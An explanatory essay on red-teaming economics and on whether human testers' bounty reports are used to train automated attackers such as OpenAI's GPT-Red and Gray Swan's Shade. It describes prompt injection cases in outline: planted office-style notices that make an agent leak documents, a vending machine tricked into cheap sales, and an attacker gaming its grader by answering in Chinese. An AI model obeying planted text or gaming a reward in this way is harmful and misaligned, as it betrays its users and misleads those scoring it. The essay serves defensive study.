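# Keeping human red-teamers when their findings train automated attackers

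## Who tests AI systems for pay, and why their supply is in doubt

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm, so that its makers can fix the flaws. AI developers red-team their models before and after release. Their employees do part of the work, and outsiders do much of the rest, earning a fee, a prize or public credit for the flaws they find.

Developers now also build AI systems to do this testing, and the attacks that people have already submitted are an obvious source of training data. Testers who think they are training their own replacements may stop taking part, and safety testing may lose people it cannot do without.

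These testers mostly look for jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, usually to make it act against its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a person who asks an agent, an AI system that takes actions for someone, to answer the night's email. Planted text in one message makes the agent send the person's bank statements to a stranger.

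### From a finding to a payment

Suppose a contributor, an outside person who looks for flaws and submits them for pay, prizes or credit, spends a few evenings testing an agent of this kind. Her finding is that when she plants text in a message to her own test account, the agent forwards a document it should have kept private. She repeats the attack many times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input and one success doesn't prove much. OpenAI (2026), for instance, pays for reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least half the time.

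She then writes a report that describes the finding and shows how to reproduce it. HackerOne, a platform that connects contributors with organisations that want testing, asks in its *Post-Submission Guide* for numbered steps, a working demonstration, a comparison of expected and actual behaviour, and an account of the damage an attacker could do.

The next step is triage, which means checking the report for validity, duplication and severity. If the organisation has bought HackerOne's triage service, an AI system looks at the report first, typically within 5 to 15 minutes, according to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*. It can close the report on its own as spam or a duplicate, ask for more information, or pass it to a human analyst. The analyst confirms the flaw, then suggests a severity and an award from the programme's price table. The organisation makes the final decision. HackerOne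 lists two to four business days for triage and about two weeks from submission to payment, though it labels these figures as placeholders. On Intigriti, another platform, the bounty is also paid once the organisation has accepted the flaw.

A tester whose report succeeds is paid, and her reputation score on HackerOne rises by seven points once the organisation has fixed the flaw. An invalid report lowers the score by five points, and spam lowers it by ten. A duplicate adds at most two points and usually earns no money. Under its public bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw. HackerOne's *Report States* counts a report as a duplicate if another contributor has already reported the flaw or if the organisation already knew about it in some other way. So a tester will usually not be paid for a flaw that the company's own testing software has already found.

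Whether or not the tester is paid, the company now has step-by-step instructions for a working attack, and the platform usually does too. A report is worth paying for if it is specific, verified and repeatable, and those same qualities make it good material for building an AI system that attacks other AI systems.

### How bounties came to cover AI models

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. Software companies had long used bounties before AI companies adopted them, at first for ordinary software faults. OpenAI opened a security bounty in April 2023 and had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Google extended an existing programme to its AI products in 2023. It had paid out more than $430,000 by October 2025, when it started a separate AI programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New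 AI Bug Bounty Program*.

Payment for getting a model to misbehave came later. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. That may be slightly overstated, since Anthropic said it already ran an invite-only programme for such flaws. In August 2024 it added a reward of up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that gets past a model's safeguards consistently and across many topics. Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 the following May. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for universal jailbreaks in biology from $25,000 to $50,000.

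Contests developed alongside the bounties. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for the leading AI labs, held its first in September 2024. Gray Swan (2024) counted 631 participants, who made about 100,000 attempts on 25 models for $40,000 in prizes. Its October 2026 contest offered $300,000, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

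Open bounties mostly exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI's public safety bounty covers hijacked agents, while its private campaigns cover jailbreaks. Anthropic's public bounty covers its code and infrastructure, and the company asks people to report jailbreaks by email. Google excludes both jailbreaks and prompt injections. One likely reason is that a fault in code usually has a definite fix, while a jailbreak may be one wording among thousands. People who are good at jailbreaks but have no invitation to a private campaign will find paid work mainly in contests.

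### Open contributors, invited experts and staff

Anyone may enter an open programme, and entrants have varied backgrounds. Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude* profiled Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company. He had entered more than 1,000 challenges on Gray Swan's contest site, the Arena, and made $10,000 in almost a year, or less than $10 a challenge. He started because he found it funny to watch models fail. Kahn reports that the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

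Gray Swan argues for such a crowd because professional engagements cannot predict what the public will do to a model after its release. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also argues, in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, that a fixed set of test attacks becomes outdated because real attackers keep adapting. In the contest CAISI analysed, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts on 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model.

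Developers pick invited experts for what they know, and the experts work under contract or a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) lists natural science, cybersecurity, regional politics and languages among the kinds of knowledge the company looks for. These testers may get an early version of a model that has no safeguards yet. Some work through specialist firms such as Irregular. Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired Irregular. Others work in the private arenas that Gray Swan runs for the laboratories. OpenAI's biology programme falls between invited expert testing and a bounty, because it pays for each finding but admits people only by application and has them sign a confidentiality agreement.

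Red-teamers on staff at AI labs earn a salary whether or not they find anything in a given month. They also study how AI models perform as attackers. For example, Fortune (2025) describes a talk by a member of Anthropic's red team on how the company's model, Claude, had outperformed many human competitors in hacking contests.

People move between these groups, mostly from open contributing into contract work or jobs. Joey Melo won a prompt injection contest run by the security company Pangea in March 2025 and was working there as a red-teaming specialist a few months later (IT Brew, 2025). Gray Swan picks the testers for its private work from the Arena's top performers. The supply of open contributors is the first concern because they can stop at any time without breaking a contract or giving up a job. A shortage among them would therefore probably reach the other two groups after a while.

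### Automated attackers

An automated attacker is an AI system built to find flaws in other systems without a person writing each attack. It sends an input to the target, examines the response and tries something different. During training, a scoring program rewards it for successful attacks, and over many rounds it gets better at producing them.

Developers want an automated attacker partly for scale. When OpenAI introduced its own, GPT‑Red, in July 2026, it said that human exercises take a lot of time and produce too few examples to train a more robust model. Developers also want speed. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI uses automated red-teaming to find and patch holes in its browser agent before criminals exploit them. An automated attacker can also run the same tests on every version of a model, whereas a person learns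 from attacking one version and approaches the next differently. Repeating the tests makes scores comparable across versions, and Gray Swan sells such comparisons.

In 2024, OpenAI wrote that automated red-teamers tended either to repeat familiar strategies or to come up with new ones that didn't work. To address this, its researchers added a reward for attacks that differed from earlier attempts. Another possible remedy is a large collection of varied attacks by people, each of which had worked on a real model. Platforms and developers have such collections.

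### The worry as five claims

People often worry that training automated attackers on human testers' work will make the testers leave. This worry combines at least five separate claims, and its full form holds only if all of them are true.

1. Companies use contributors' reports to build automated attackers. This is a matter of fact about particular companies, and the answer may differ from one to the next. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises an attacker "trained on diverse Arena attack strategies". Another company might build one without using any outsider's report.

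2. Those attackers take findings that would have earned people money. They could do so by reaching a flaw first, which turns the contributor's report into a duplicate. Or the developer could use the attacker to harden a model before release, so that the flaw is gone by the time anyone looks. An attacker that found only flaws no person would have noticed would take nothing from anybody.

3. Contributors' expected pay falls, or they feel wronged. Expected pay is not the advertised reward. It is roughly the reward multiplied by the chance of winning it, set against the hours the search takes. OpenAI raised its top security reward to nearly $172,000 in November 2026, as Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reported, and a typical contributor's expected pay could still have fallen that month. Feeling wronged is a different matter, and in the HackerOne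 dispute of 2026 the grievance was about the use of reports.

4. Contributors leave, withhold findings or never start. Lower pay need not lead to any of these. Bettridge began for fun, and others may want the reputation. The three responses are also unequally visible: people who leave show up in participation figures, but someone who keeps a good finding back may go on submitting minor ones, and a person who never signed up leaves no record.

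5. Safety testing needs these people and cannot replace them. If staff, invited experts or the automated attackers themselves could find the same flaws, the loss would be unfair to contributors perhaps, but it would not make AI systems less safe. Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, takes the other side. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, argues that everyone who hunts with the same AI models shares the same blind spots. Her company makes its living by supplying human testers.

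An argument that depends on five claims can be weaker than it sounds. If each claim had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. The same conclusion can also be reached without the claim about lost findings, because a contributor who resents what a company did with her report may quit before any automated attacker has cost her money.

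### Automation and training on reports as separate causes

Automated attackers would still exist even if every company promised never to train on contributors' reports and kept that promise. Developers can train an attacker against their own models, and rival testers can rent a general-purpose model and point it at a target. In 2026, the start-up Hacktron AI used Claude to help exploit flaws at OpenAI and reach an internal code repository, for which OpenAI paid it $6,500 (Waqas, 2026, *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty*). In conventional security work, a December 2025 study by Stanford and Gray Swan, summarised in Gray Swan's *Latest News*, found that purpose-built AI agents can outperform most human professionals at penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into an organisation's systems) at a fraction of the cost.

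So automation could shrink the pool of contributors even if no reports were used for training. The effect of training on reports is only the difference between what an automated attacker finds with them and what it would have found without them.

In a hypothetical example, a contributor sells ten findings a year at $500 each, for $5,000. Rivals using general-purpose AI tools start reporting four of them before she does, and her income drops to $3,000. The company then trains an automated attacker on old reports, and it finds one more first. That leaves her with $2,500, half her original income. A ban on training would restore only $500 of the $2,500 she lost, though she may well blame the training because it used her own work.

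The remedy depends on why people leave. If they leave because their reports are used for training, better terms for the use of their data, or a payment for reuse, might keep them. If they leave because of automation, those terms would change little, and a programme would do better to steer people towards flaws that software misses, or to pay them for something other than being first to report a flaw. The two causes can also affect different people. Someone who hunts common flaws for income has most to fear from automation of any kind, while a specialist with unusual techniques may mind the training far more.

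There may also be other causes. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn in October 2026 that fewer people were both able and willing to red-team the leading models than before. He said this was because the work had changed. Tricking a chatbot once took little more than a knack for words, but attacking an agent means setting up web pages, files and tools for it to encounter, and fewer people know how to do that.

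## Tracing how a person's finding reaches an automated attacker

Claim 1 was that companies use contributors' reports to build automated attackers. Gray Swan says it does this. OpenAI apparently did not use such reports to train GPT‑Red, at least not directly. The model learned by attacking other models, and OpenAI mentions no human attacks in its description of the training.

A finding can reach an automated attacker by at least six routes, and each leaves different evidence. In the earlier example, a contributor planted a message that made an agent forward a private document. Suppose the agent obeyed only when her message looked like a routine notice from the user's office, and did so in 14 of 20 tries. After triage, her report contains four things a developer could use: the exact wording, the idea behind it, the setting in which it worked, and a verdict that the flaw is real.

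### Training use and context use

Training a model on the report changes the model's parameters. In the simplest method, imitation, an engineer uses the report to pair the setting and the attacker's goal with the contributor's wording, and training makes the model more likely to produce that wording in that setting. One pair has very little effect, but with thousands of pairs from many people, the model starts to produce variations and combinations that nobody submitted.

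An inventory of the training data that lists a red-teamer's report number, or a training file whose text matches her report, would prove that the report was used to train the attacker. The finished model is much weaker evidence, because nobody can read a report back out of its parameters. But models sometimes repeat distinctive passages word for word, so an auditor could put a harmless nonsense phrase into a test report and check later whether the attacker ever produces it. If the phrase appears, the test report got into the training data somehow, but its absence wouldn't rule that out, because the company may have paraphrased its reports first.

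In context use, the developer shows the model a report, or a note based on it, while the model is working, without changing its parameters. In the example, the attacker's instructions might include a remark that this agent trusts anything resembling office mail, and the attacker would write its own notice based on that. The attacker would then be using the contributor's idea, but perhaps none of her words. The records to request are the attacker's stored instructions and any library of examples or notes that it can search.

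Several research systems work this way. For *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse from a model's internal activity, researchers put a catalogue of tactics in their attacker's prompt to vary its approach. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes an attacker that keeps a memory of attacks, chooses among them by past performance and adds new ones as they emerge. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) surveys cruder versions, which replay a stored collection of attack prompts or adapt a single prompt until it works. OpenAI found that a few examples or general guidance on strategy also steered GPT‑Red well, so someone there could give it a contributor's report without retraining it.

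If a contributor later wants to withdraw her report, the developer can end context use by deleting a file. To undo training use, it generally has to return to a version of the model that wasn't trained on the report and train again from there.

In practice, findings supplied to a model as context can also shape later training. The attacker in the misuse paper used its catalogue as context, and the researchers then trained their detectors on the interactions it produced. A company could train an attacker on such interactions too. It could then keep to the letter of a promise never to train on reports and still end up with a model that had learned from them indirectly.

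### From Gray Swan's Arena to Shade

Gray Swan's automated attacker is called Shade. *Stay Ahead of AI Threats*, a company page for corporate customers, promises that every Shade scan incorporates the latest discoveries from the Arena, including publicly undocumented attacks. Gray Swan's *Find AI Failures Before They Find You* traces every attack pattern that Shade runs to intelligence from the Arena, but also advertises "novel inputs". Both claims could be true if people supply the patterns and Shade words the attacks.

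Those promises could mean either training an attacker on people's findings or putting the findings in its context. Gray Swan more specifically claims to have trained its attacker on Arena strategies. Zico Kolter of Gray Swan, who also sits on OpenAI's board, explained the need for such data in June 2026 on the Latent Space podcast episode *Red-Teaming after Mythos*. He said that ordinary frontier models make bad red-teamers, partly because they refuse the work. He also said that a good attacker needs specialised training, which takes lots of data from people because they have traditionally been much better at red-teaming.

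These accounts all come from Gray Swan, which sells access to fresh attacks and so has a reason to exaggerate how fast they reach its product. It has less reason to make up the claim that it trains on them. Retraining a model before every scan would be slow, so Gray Swan probably gives the model the newest attacks as context and trains it less often, but this is a guess. A contributor also can't tell from these accounts whether her own attack was used.

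The contest that CAISI analysed shows more clearly how attacks become usable data. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that contestants produced 8,648 successful attacks. The organisers sampled up to nine for each pairing of model and scenario to create a benchmark of 2,679. They also had an AI model label every submission with the strategies it used, sorted more than 150,000 labels into nearly 1,000 clusters, and reduced those to 27 named strategies with a short description of each. They made the list for analysis, but an automated attacker could use it almost unchanged as strategy notes.

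Each participating developer then received copies of the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, for robustness research. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI received all the attacks. The public received 95, all against one open-weight model, and none of them worked on a closed model. A contestant who broke a closed model may therefore have her wording in the files of at least four organisations, and an audit of Gray Swan would cover only one of them.

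### Triage verdicts as a reward signal

An experienced analyst's verdict on whether a report is valid contains far less information than the report, but it is very well suited to reinforcement learning because it is a score. In this kind of machine learning, a model produces something and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform, believes some security firms collect these scores on purpose. It has linked some accounts to organisations that "appear to be" using its triage service as training input. Bugcrowd says these organisations repeatedly send low-detail reports from several accounts, then use the outcomes to teach their AI systems what counts as a valid finding. This breaks the platform's terms of service.

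Bugcrowd has access to the account data and its accusation is plausible, but it is far from proven. Bugcrowd names no firm, and the decisive evidence would be in the firms' own training logs. Its queues had grown by more than 334 per cent in three weeks, but it blames this partly on novices with AI tools and automated bulk submission, so the figure doesn't measure harvesting. The complaint also concerns bug reports in general rather than attacks on AI models.

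The automated attacker here learns mostly from the analyst's judgement. The contributor in the example is exposed only if a firm happens to submit a vague version of her flaw and the analyst closes it as a duplicate, which would tell the firm that the flaw exists. An auditor would check whether the firm's submissions match the rewards stored in its training logs. A platform could also train on its own archive, which already stores her report with its verdict. In that case, the auditor would look for an export from the triage database to whoever trains the models.

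### Tests, staff know-how and defences

Developers were turning people's findings into automatic tests well before GPT‑Red. In November 2024 OpenAI said it could use data from a red-teaming campaign, once checked for quality, for repeatable evaluations of later models, as it had done with its o1 models. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) likewise lists automated evaluations among the things that outside testing can contribute to. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a similar process at Gray Swan, which continuously added contestants' submissions to open benchmarks and leaderboards. These examples all concern testing the models that companies release, and OpenAI's 2024 account is not evidence of how it builds attackers now.

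However, the same method can be used with an automated attacker. An engineer rebuilds the contributor's test mailbox with the private document in it, deletes the text the contributor planted, and has the attacker write a replacement. A program checks whether the document leaves the mailbox. The attacker therefore gets her setting but not her wording. If the attacker trains in this mailbox, her report shapes its parameters. If engineers only use the mailbox to score the attacker, its parameters don't change, but her scenario may still influence which version they keep. Each scenario file should record who created it, from what source, and whether it was for training or scoring.

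Other knowledge reaches the attacker through what employees have learned. An engineer reads fifty reports, sees that office-style notices keep working, and writes a template or an instruction based on that. The general idea is passed on without anyone's name attached. GPT‑Red tests its drafts with a tool that OpenAI modeled on human red-teamers, who refine an attack step by step. People also take their know-how to new jobs, for instance when Arena contestants take on private work. A design document or a code comment might cite a particular report, but often there will be no record, and interviews with staff may be the best an auditor can do. A rule against this route would be hard to distinguish from a ban on learning on the job.

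A developer can also train a defence on a finding. Gray Swan sells a filter called Cygnal, which blocks hostile inputs and unsafe outputs while customers use their agents. Gray Swan's *Your AI Systems Will Misbehave* describes it as "trained on the attacks that reliably work" against the latest models, and the company updates its detection models as new patterns appear. The company's *Close the AI Attack Surface* says that each vulnerability Shade finds becomes something Cygnal blocks.

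A filter that recognises fake office notices may reduce the contributor's earnings more than an automated attacker would, because her technique stops earning money on every system behind that filter, and close variants may stop too. An automated attacker that trains against the hardened system gets no reward for her trick and has to find another. Her finding therefore influences the attacker indirectly, even without access to her report.

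The filter's training files would prove that her finding took this route. Running her attack on the versions before and after an update would show only that the technique had stopped working, which could have happened for other reasons. For example, OpenAI replayed the human attacks from the Gray Swan contest against GPT‑5.6, the model it had hardened with GPT‑Red, and every one failed, although OpenAI says it had kept those attacks out of the model's training. The grader had scored one attack as a success, but a human check showed that this was a mistake.

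### How OpenAI trained GPT‑Red

OpenAI used self-play reinforcement learning to train an attacker model and a group of defender models at the same time, rewarding the attacker and the defenders for opposite outcomes.

In each round, the training program picks a task, such as finding a fact in a user's files, and a defender to carry it out. The program also picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as the body of an email or a single search result, and gives GPT‑Red a harmful goal, such as getting the defender to send simulated private data to an outside address. GPT‑Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender through a tool, sees the response, and revises. When it finishes revising or runs out of time, it submits a final version, and the program discards the practice runs.

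Automatic checks then look for cheating, such as changing something a real outsider couldn't reach, and invalid attacks earn no reward. If the attack is valid, the program inserts it and lets the defender continue. GPT‑Red earns a reward if the harmful goal is achieved, and the defender earns one if it ignores the planted text and finishes the original task. Training then adjusts both models, so each starts the next round slightly better at its task.

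This can work without a library of human attacks because each side keeps making the other's task harder. Crude attacks succeed at first. As the defender learns to resist them, the attacker succeeds less often and has to find new attacks to earn a reward. In preliminary runs with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow family of tricks, so OpenAI trained GPT‑Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. The whole run took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent flagship models.

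OpenAI's earlier automated attackers also relied on machine-generated material. In its 2024 research, a language model generated the attacker's goals. OpenAI's attacker for its browser agent learned from its own successes and failures, and used a simulator to predict how the agent would react to each draft attack.

### Human attacks in the GPT‑Red paper

OpenAI had another reason not to rely on human attacks. A model that trains on a limited collection quickly learns the patterns in it but stays vulnerable to anyone who adapts. For GPT‑Red, engineers mostly took existing tasks that teach useful skills, such as browsing or coding, and added a place in each for hostile text. The chat scenarios expand on *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model wrote the tasks and another model wrote the attacks.

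Both papers use people's attacks as tests. Guo and colleagues tested their trained model on a fixed set of attacks from a human red-teaming campaign. The GPT‑Red team took scenarios from the Gray Swan contest, removed the human attack from each, and had GPT‑Red write a replacement. GPT‑Red's attacks succeeded far more often than the contestants' attacks.

The paper contains no sign that OpenAI trained GPT‑Red on contributors' reports, but it doesn't rule out every indirect route. OpenAI writes that it converted existing tasks for "most" of its training datasets, which leaves some unexplained. GPT‑Red also started from the parameters of GPT‑5.5 and trained against a range of earlier models. OpenAI lists human red-teamers' inputs among the usual materials for teaching models to resist attacks, so those earlier models may well have learned from them, and GPT‑Red could have inherited something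 from those models.

OpenAI credits an early version of GPT‑Red with discovering a novel class of attack, in which planted text imitates the target model's own reasoning. Contestants in the Gray Swan contest, held in late 2025, had used the same kind of strategy in nearly 14,000 submissions, and Dziemian and colleagues found that it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies. The resemblance looks suspicious at first because OpenAI had helped design the contest and was among the developers due to receive the attacks on their own models, and one of its researchers is an author of both papers.

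OpenAI, however, maintains that GPT‑Red discovered the attack independently and that it was novel at the time, and cites another team that found it at about the same time. Self-play rewards whatever works, so it ought to rediscover tricks that work well for people. The resemblance therefore can't settle whether GPT‑Red got the attack from people. Knowing when a training run first produced the attack and when the contest data reached OpenAI might settle it, but the public record isn't precise enough. For example, OpenAI began training its released models on attacks from GPT‑Red's precursors with GPT‑5.2 according to the paper, but with GPT‑5.3 according to the announcement.

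### Questions for an auditor

An auditor tracing the example report should start from its number and ask for documents before explanations.

1. Who has held a copy of the report, and from what date? This includes sponsors, customers and government institutes as well as the platform.
2. Does the training inventory of any later attacker list the report, a paraphrase of it, or attacks that a model generated from it?
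3. Which model did the attacker start from, and what attack data did that model learn from?
4. What was in the attacker's instructions, example files and searchable notes on the day of a given scan, and who added each entry?
5. Did anyone save what the attacker produced with those notes in view, and train another model on it?
6. Where do the attacker's rewards come from? If people's verdicts supply them, did those people agree to it?
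7. Which scenarios did engineers build from reports, and did the attacker practise on them or only face them as tests?
8. Which filters or models trained on the report as a defence, and when did its technique stop working?
9. When did the attacker first produce the technique, and had anyone on its team read the report by then?
10. How much worse does the attacker perform without contributors' reports? Training two small attackers that differ only in whether they saw the reports would give a rough answer.

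## Deciding which tests still need people

Claim 2 was that automated attackers take paid findings from people, and claim 5 was that safety testing can't replace those people. Both claims depend on how much of their work the software can do.

In published comparisons with automated attackers, results range from people losing heavily to people clearly winning, partly because researchers counted different things. If 100 people each have an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking a system, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. A researcher could report either 5 per cent or 99.4 per cent as the human success rate.

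### GPT‑Red and the Gray Swan contest

OpenAI reported the most lopsided result. In its copy of the Gray Swan contest, GPT‑Red succeeded against GPT‑5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios and people in 13 per cent. GPT‑Red could try drafts on GPT‑5.1 before submitting an attack, whereas the human figure appears to come from attacks OpenAI had stored from the original contest.

OpenAI doesn't state how many attempts either side had. It plots the attackers' success against the number of practice queries, but doesn't say how many queries were allowed for the 84 per cent result. Dziemian and colleagues counted 464 human contestants, who together made an average of about 21,000 attempts per model. GPT‑5.1 received the fewest because it was included only in the last wave.

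The contest's benchmark holds at most nine successful attacks per model and scenario, and it includes 109 that beat GPT‑5.1. People must therefore have beaten GPT‑5.1 in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32 per cent, so the 13 per cent can't be the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded. The 13 per cent is probably an average over single stored attacks, many of which contestants may have written for other models. GPT‑Red might still win a comparison on equal terms, but probably by a smaller margin.

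OpenAI also tested GPT‑5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. It did about as well as the people when it had no practice queries and much better when it had some, so practice probably accounts for part of GPT‑Red's lead. In a footnote, OpenAI says the result doesn't mean GPT‑Red is better than people in general, since people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss. GPT‑Red has also had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks.

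GPT‑Red has also shown skill outside this contest, in two tests where no people competed. After practising on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, it got the real machine to sell an expensive item for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. The other test had ten unfamiliar tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. GPT‑5.5 did about as well as GPT‑Red on the easy tasks but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT‑Red kept finding attacks.

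### Crowds, individuals and scripts

People did much better than an automated attacker on the 29 prompt injection scenarios tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The automated attacker used a language model to rewrite earlier attempts, guided by scores from another model, for up to 800 queries per scenario. It succeeded in 69 per cent of the scenarios, while for each scenario at least one person succeeded.

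But the crowd sometimes had several hundred people per scenario, while the search was run only once. Nasr and colleagues expect that more runs would have helped the search considerably, because its results varied a lot. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. In 2025, then, one run of a fairly simple automated attacker did about as well as one strong contestant, and the people outperformed it through their combined attempts.

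A few people can account for most of what a crowd produces. In the Gray Swan contest, the 50 most active contestants made about 88 per cent of the attempts. Dziemian and colleagues also found five families of attacks that worked almost unchanged across models and scenarios. The largest family worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Four people had each written all the attacks in one of these families, and losing those four might have hurt the contest more than losing a few hundred others.

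*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges in Crucible, a practice arena run by the company Dreadnode. Users eventually solved a challenge in 69.5 per cent of cases when they automated their attacks and in 47.6 per cent when they worked manually. Fewer than 2 per cent of individual attempts succeeded.

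"Automated" here mostly means a person wrote a script. Only 347 pairs of user and challenge involved any automation, and in 187 of them the user also worked by hand. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. Users who can write such scripts are probably more skilled and persistent to begin with, so the gap of 22 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of automation alone.

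Successful manual attacks were about five times faster at the median than scripted ones, but this is partly a selection effect too, because someone who can solve a challenge in three minutes has no reason to write a script. Mulla and colleagues conclude that people are better at creative leaps and scripts at systematic search. Their timings don't entirely fit this, since on one challenge they class as systematic, people working by hand took 3.9 minutes and scripts took 25.8.

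### Professionals on a university network

The Stanford and Gray Swan study of December 2025 concerns ordinary computer security, but it gave people and AI the most equal time limits. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours of work by their own agent, ARTEMIS. The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the professionals. Nine of its eleven findings were valid.

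Using agents instead of professionals saves less than Gray Swan's summary of the study suggests. The agent version that came second cost $59 an hour to run, and a professional costs about $60. The $18 version came seventh of fifteen entrants, and only 55 per cent of its reports were valid. Both versions used models from 2025, so a repeat today would probably favour the agents more.

ARTEMIS and the people often found different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals took control of Windows machines through a graphical interface that ARTEMIS handled badly. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the people had given up on because their browsers refused to open it. The people also differed from each other. Together they found 49 distinct flaws, most of which were each found by only one or two people.

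Lin and colleagues then gave the agent hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each of them at least once, so it could carry out the attacks but needed help locating the flaws.

### What contests leave out

Contest organisers usually choose the attackers' targets. Each scenario in the Gray Swan contest specified the user's task, where an attacker could plant text, the harmful action and the test for success. In one scenario, the planted text had to make an agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read. Somebody had thought of that harm and judged it worth testing before any contestant or automated attacker started work.

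Measures of an automated attacker's coverage have the same limitation. *AutoRedClaw* (October 2026) describes an attacker that covered more combinations of risk category and strategy the longer it ran. Such coverage is useful for checking a list thoroughly, but it can't reveal that a category is missing from the list.

People sometimes notice failures that nobody had listed. Ahmad and colleagues report that outside testers of GPT‑4o's speech mode found it occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Probably nobody had written a success test for that in advance. A current model told to flag anything odd might also have caught it, but none of these comparisons tested that ability.

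They also did not test specialist knowledge or familiarity with a particular language and culture. A model might translate a local campaign message correctly but miss that one phrase is a well-known threat against an ethnic minority. Someone from the region would have to explain why the phrase matters. Software could then search for many variants, so even a real need for a person may be brief.

Ambiguous outputs also need human judges. Nasr and colleagues found that automatic scoring sometimes failed, and had people rule on appeals. An attacker can learn to exploit such failures. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the target model was told not to use emoji or pictograms. The attacker asked it to answer in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the Chinese characters as a violation, so the attacker earned its reward without exposing any safety problem.

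When success is a definite event, such as a file leaving a mailbox, a fixed program is a better judge. The company XBOW built an automated tester that reported 285 vulnerabilities and topped HackerOne's US leaderboard. XBOW's research lead credits checks that don't rely on language models, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. The ranking is some of the best evidence for claim 2, because the tool was competing with people on a platform that pays for findings. The ranking doesn't show how many of the 285 vulnerabilities people would otherwise have reported.

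People still need to check the automated attacker when it finds nothing. After training against GPT‑Red, GPT‑5.6 failed on only 0.05 per cent of that attacker's direct prompt injections. That is a large improvement against GPT‑Red, but the model may partly have learned this attacker's habits. New attacks made by people could help show whether it also resists other attackers. OpenAI's replay of old human attacks can't show this, because nobody adapted them to the new model.

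Developers still pay for such tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists further rounds of the Gray Swan contest up to August 2026 and a new bounty in which people attack agents as companies actually deploy them. This suggests that developers find human attacks useful, though perhaps as much for training data as for testing.

### Whether attackers share blind spots

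In an essay in Infosecurity Magazine, Kara Sprague of HackerOne argues that more automation won't close these gaps. She starts from an old security principle that nobody should check their own work. If the same model writes code, reviews it and approves it, a mistake it can't recognise gets through every stage. If most companies rely on the same few models, they all miss the same flaw, and a criminal who finds it can attack all of them. Running a model a hundred times doesn't help, she writes, because it produces "variations of one kind", whereas thousands of researchers start from different ideas.

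Her worry applies quite directly to GPT‑Red, which began as a copy of GPT‑5.5 and mostly attacks related models.

Sprague, whose company sells human testing, cites its growing payouts as evidence that people remain necessary. Researchers earned more than $47 million through HackerOne's platform in the first half of 2026. Growing payouts show that customers want the findings, but software might have been able to produce the same ones.

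Sprague's researchers may also be less independent than her argument requires. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, she says that nearly 90 per cent of them use frontier models. People who ask the same few models where to look could end up with the same blind spots. Sprague also accepts that an independent check could come from a different model or method instead of a person. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* similarly warns against relying on any single tester, human or automated.

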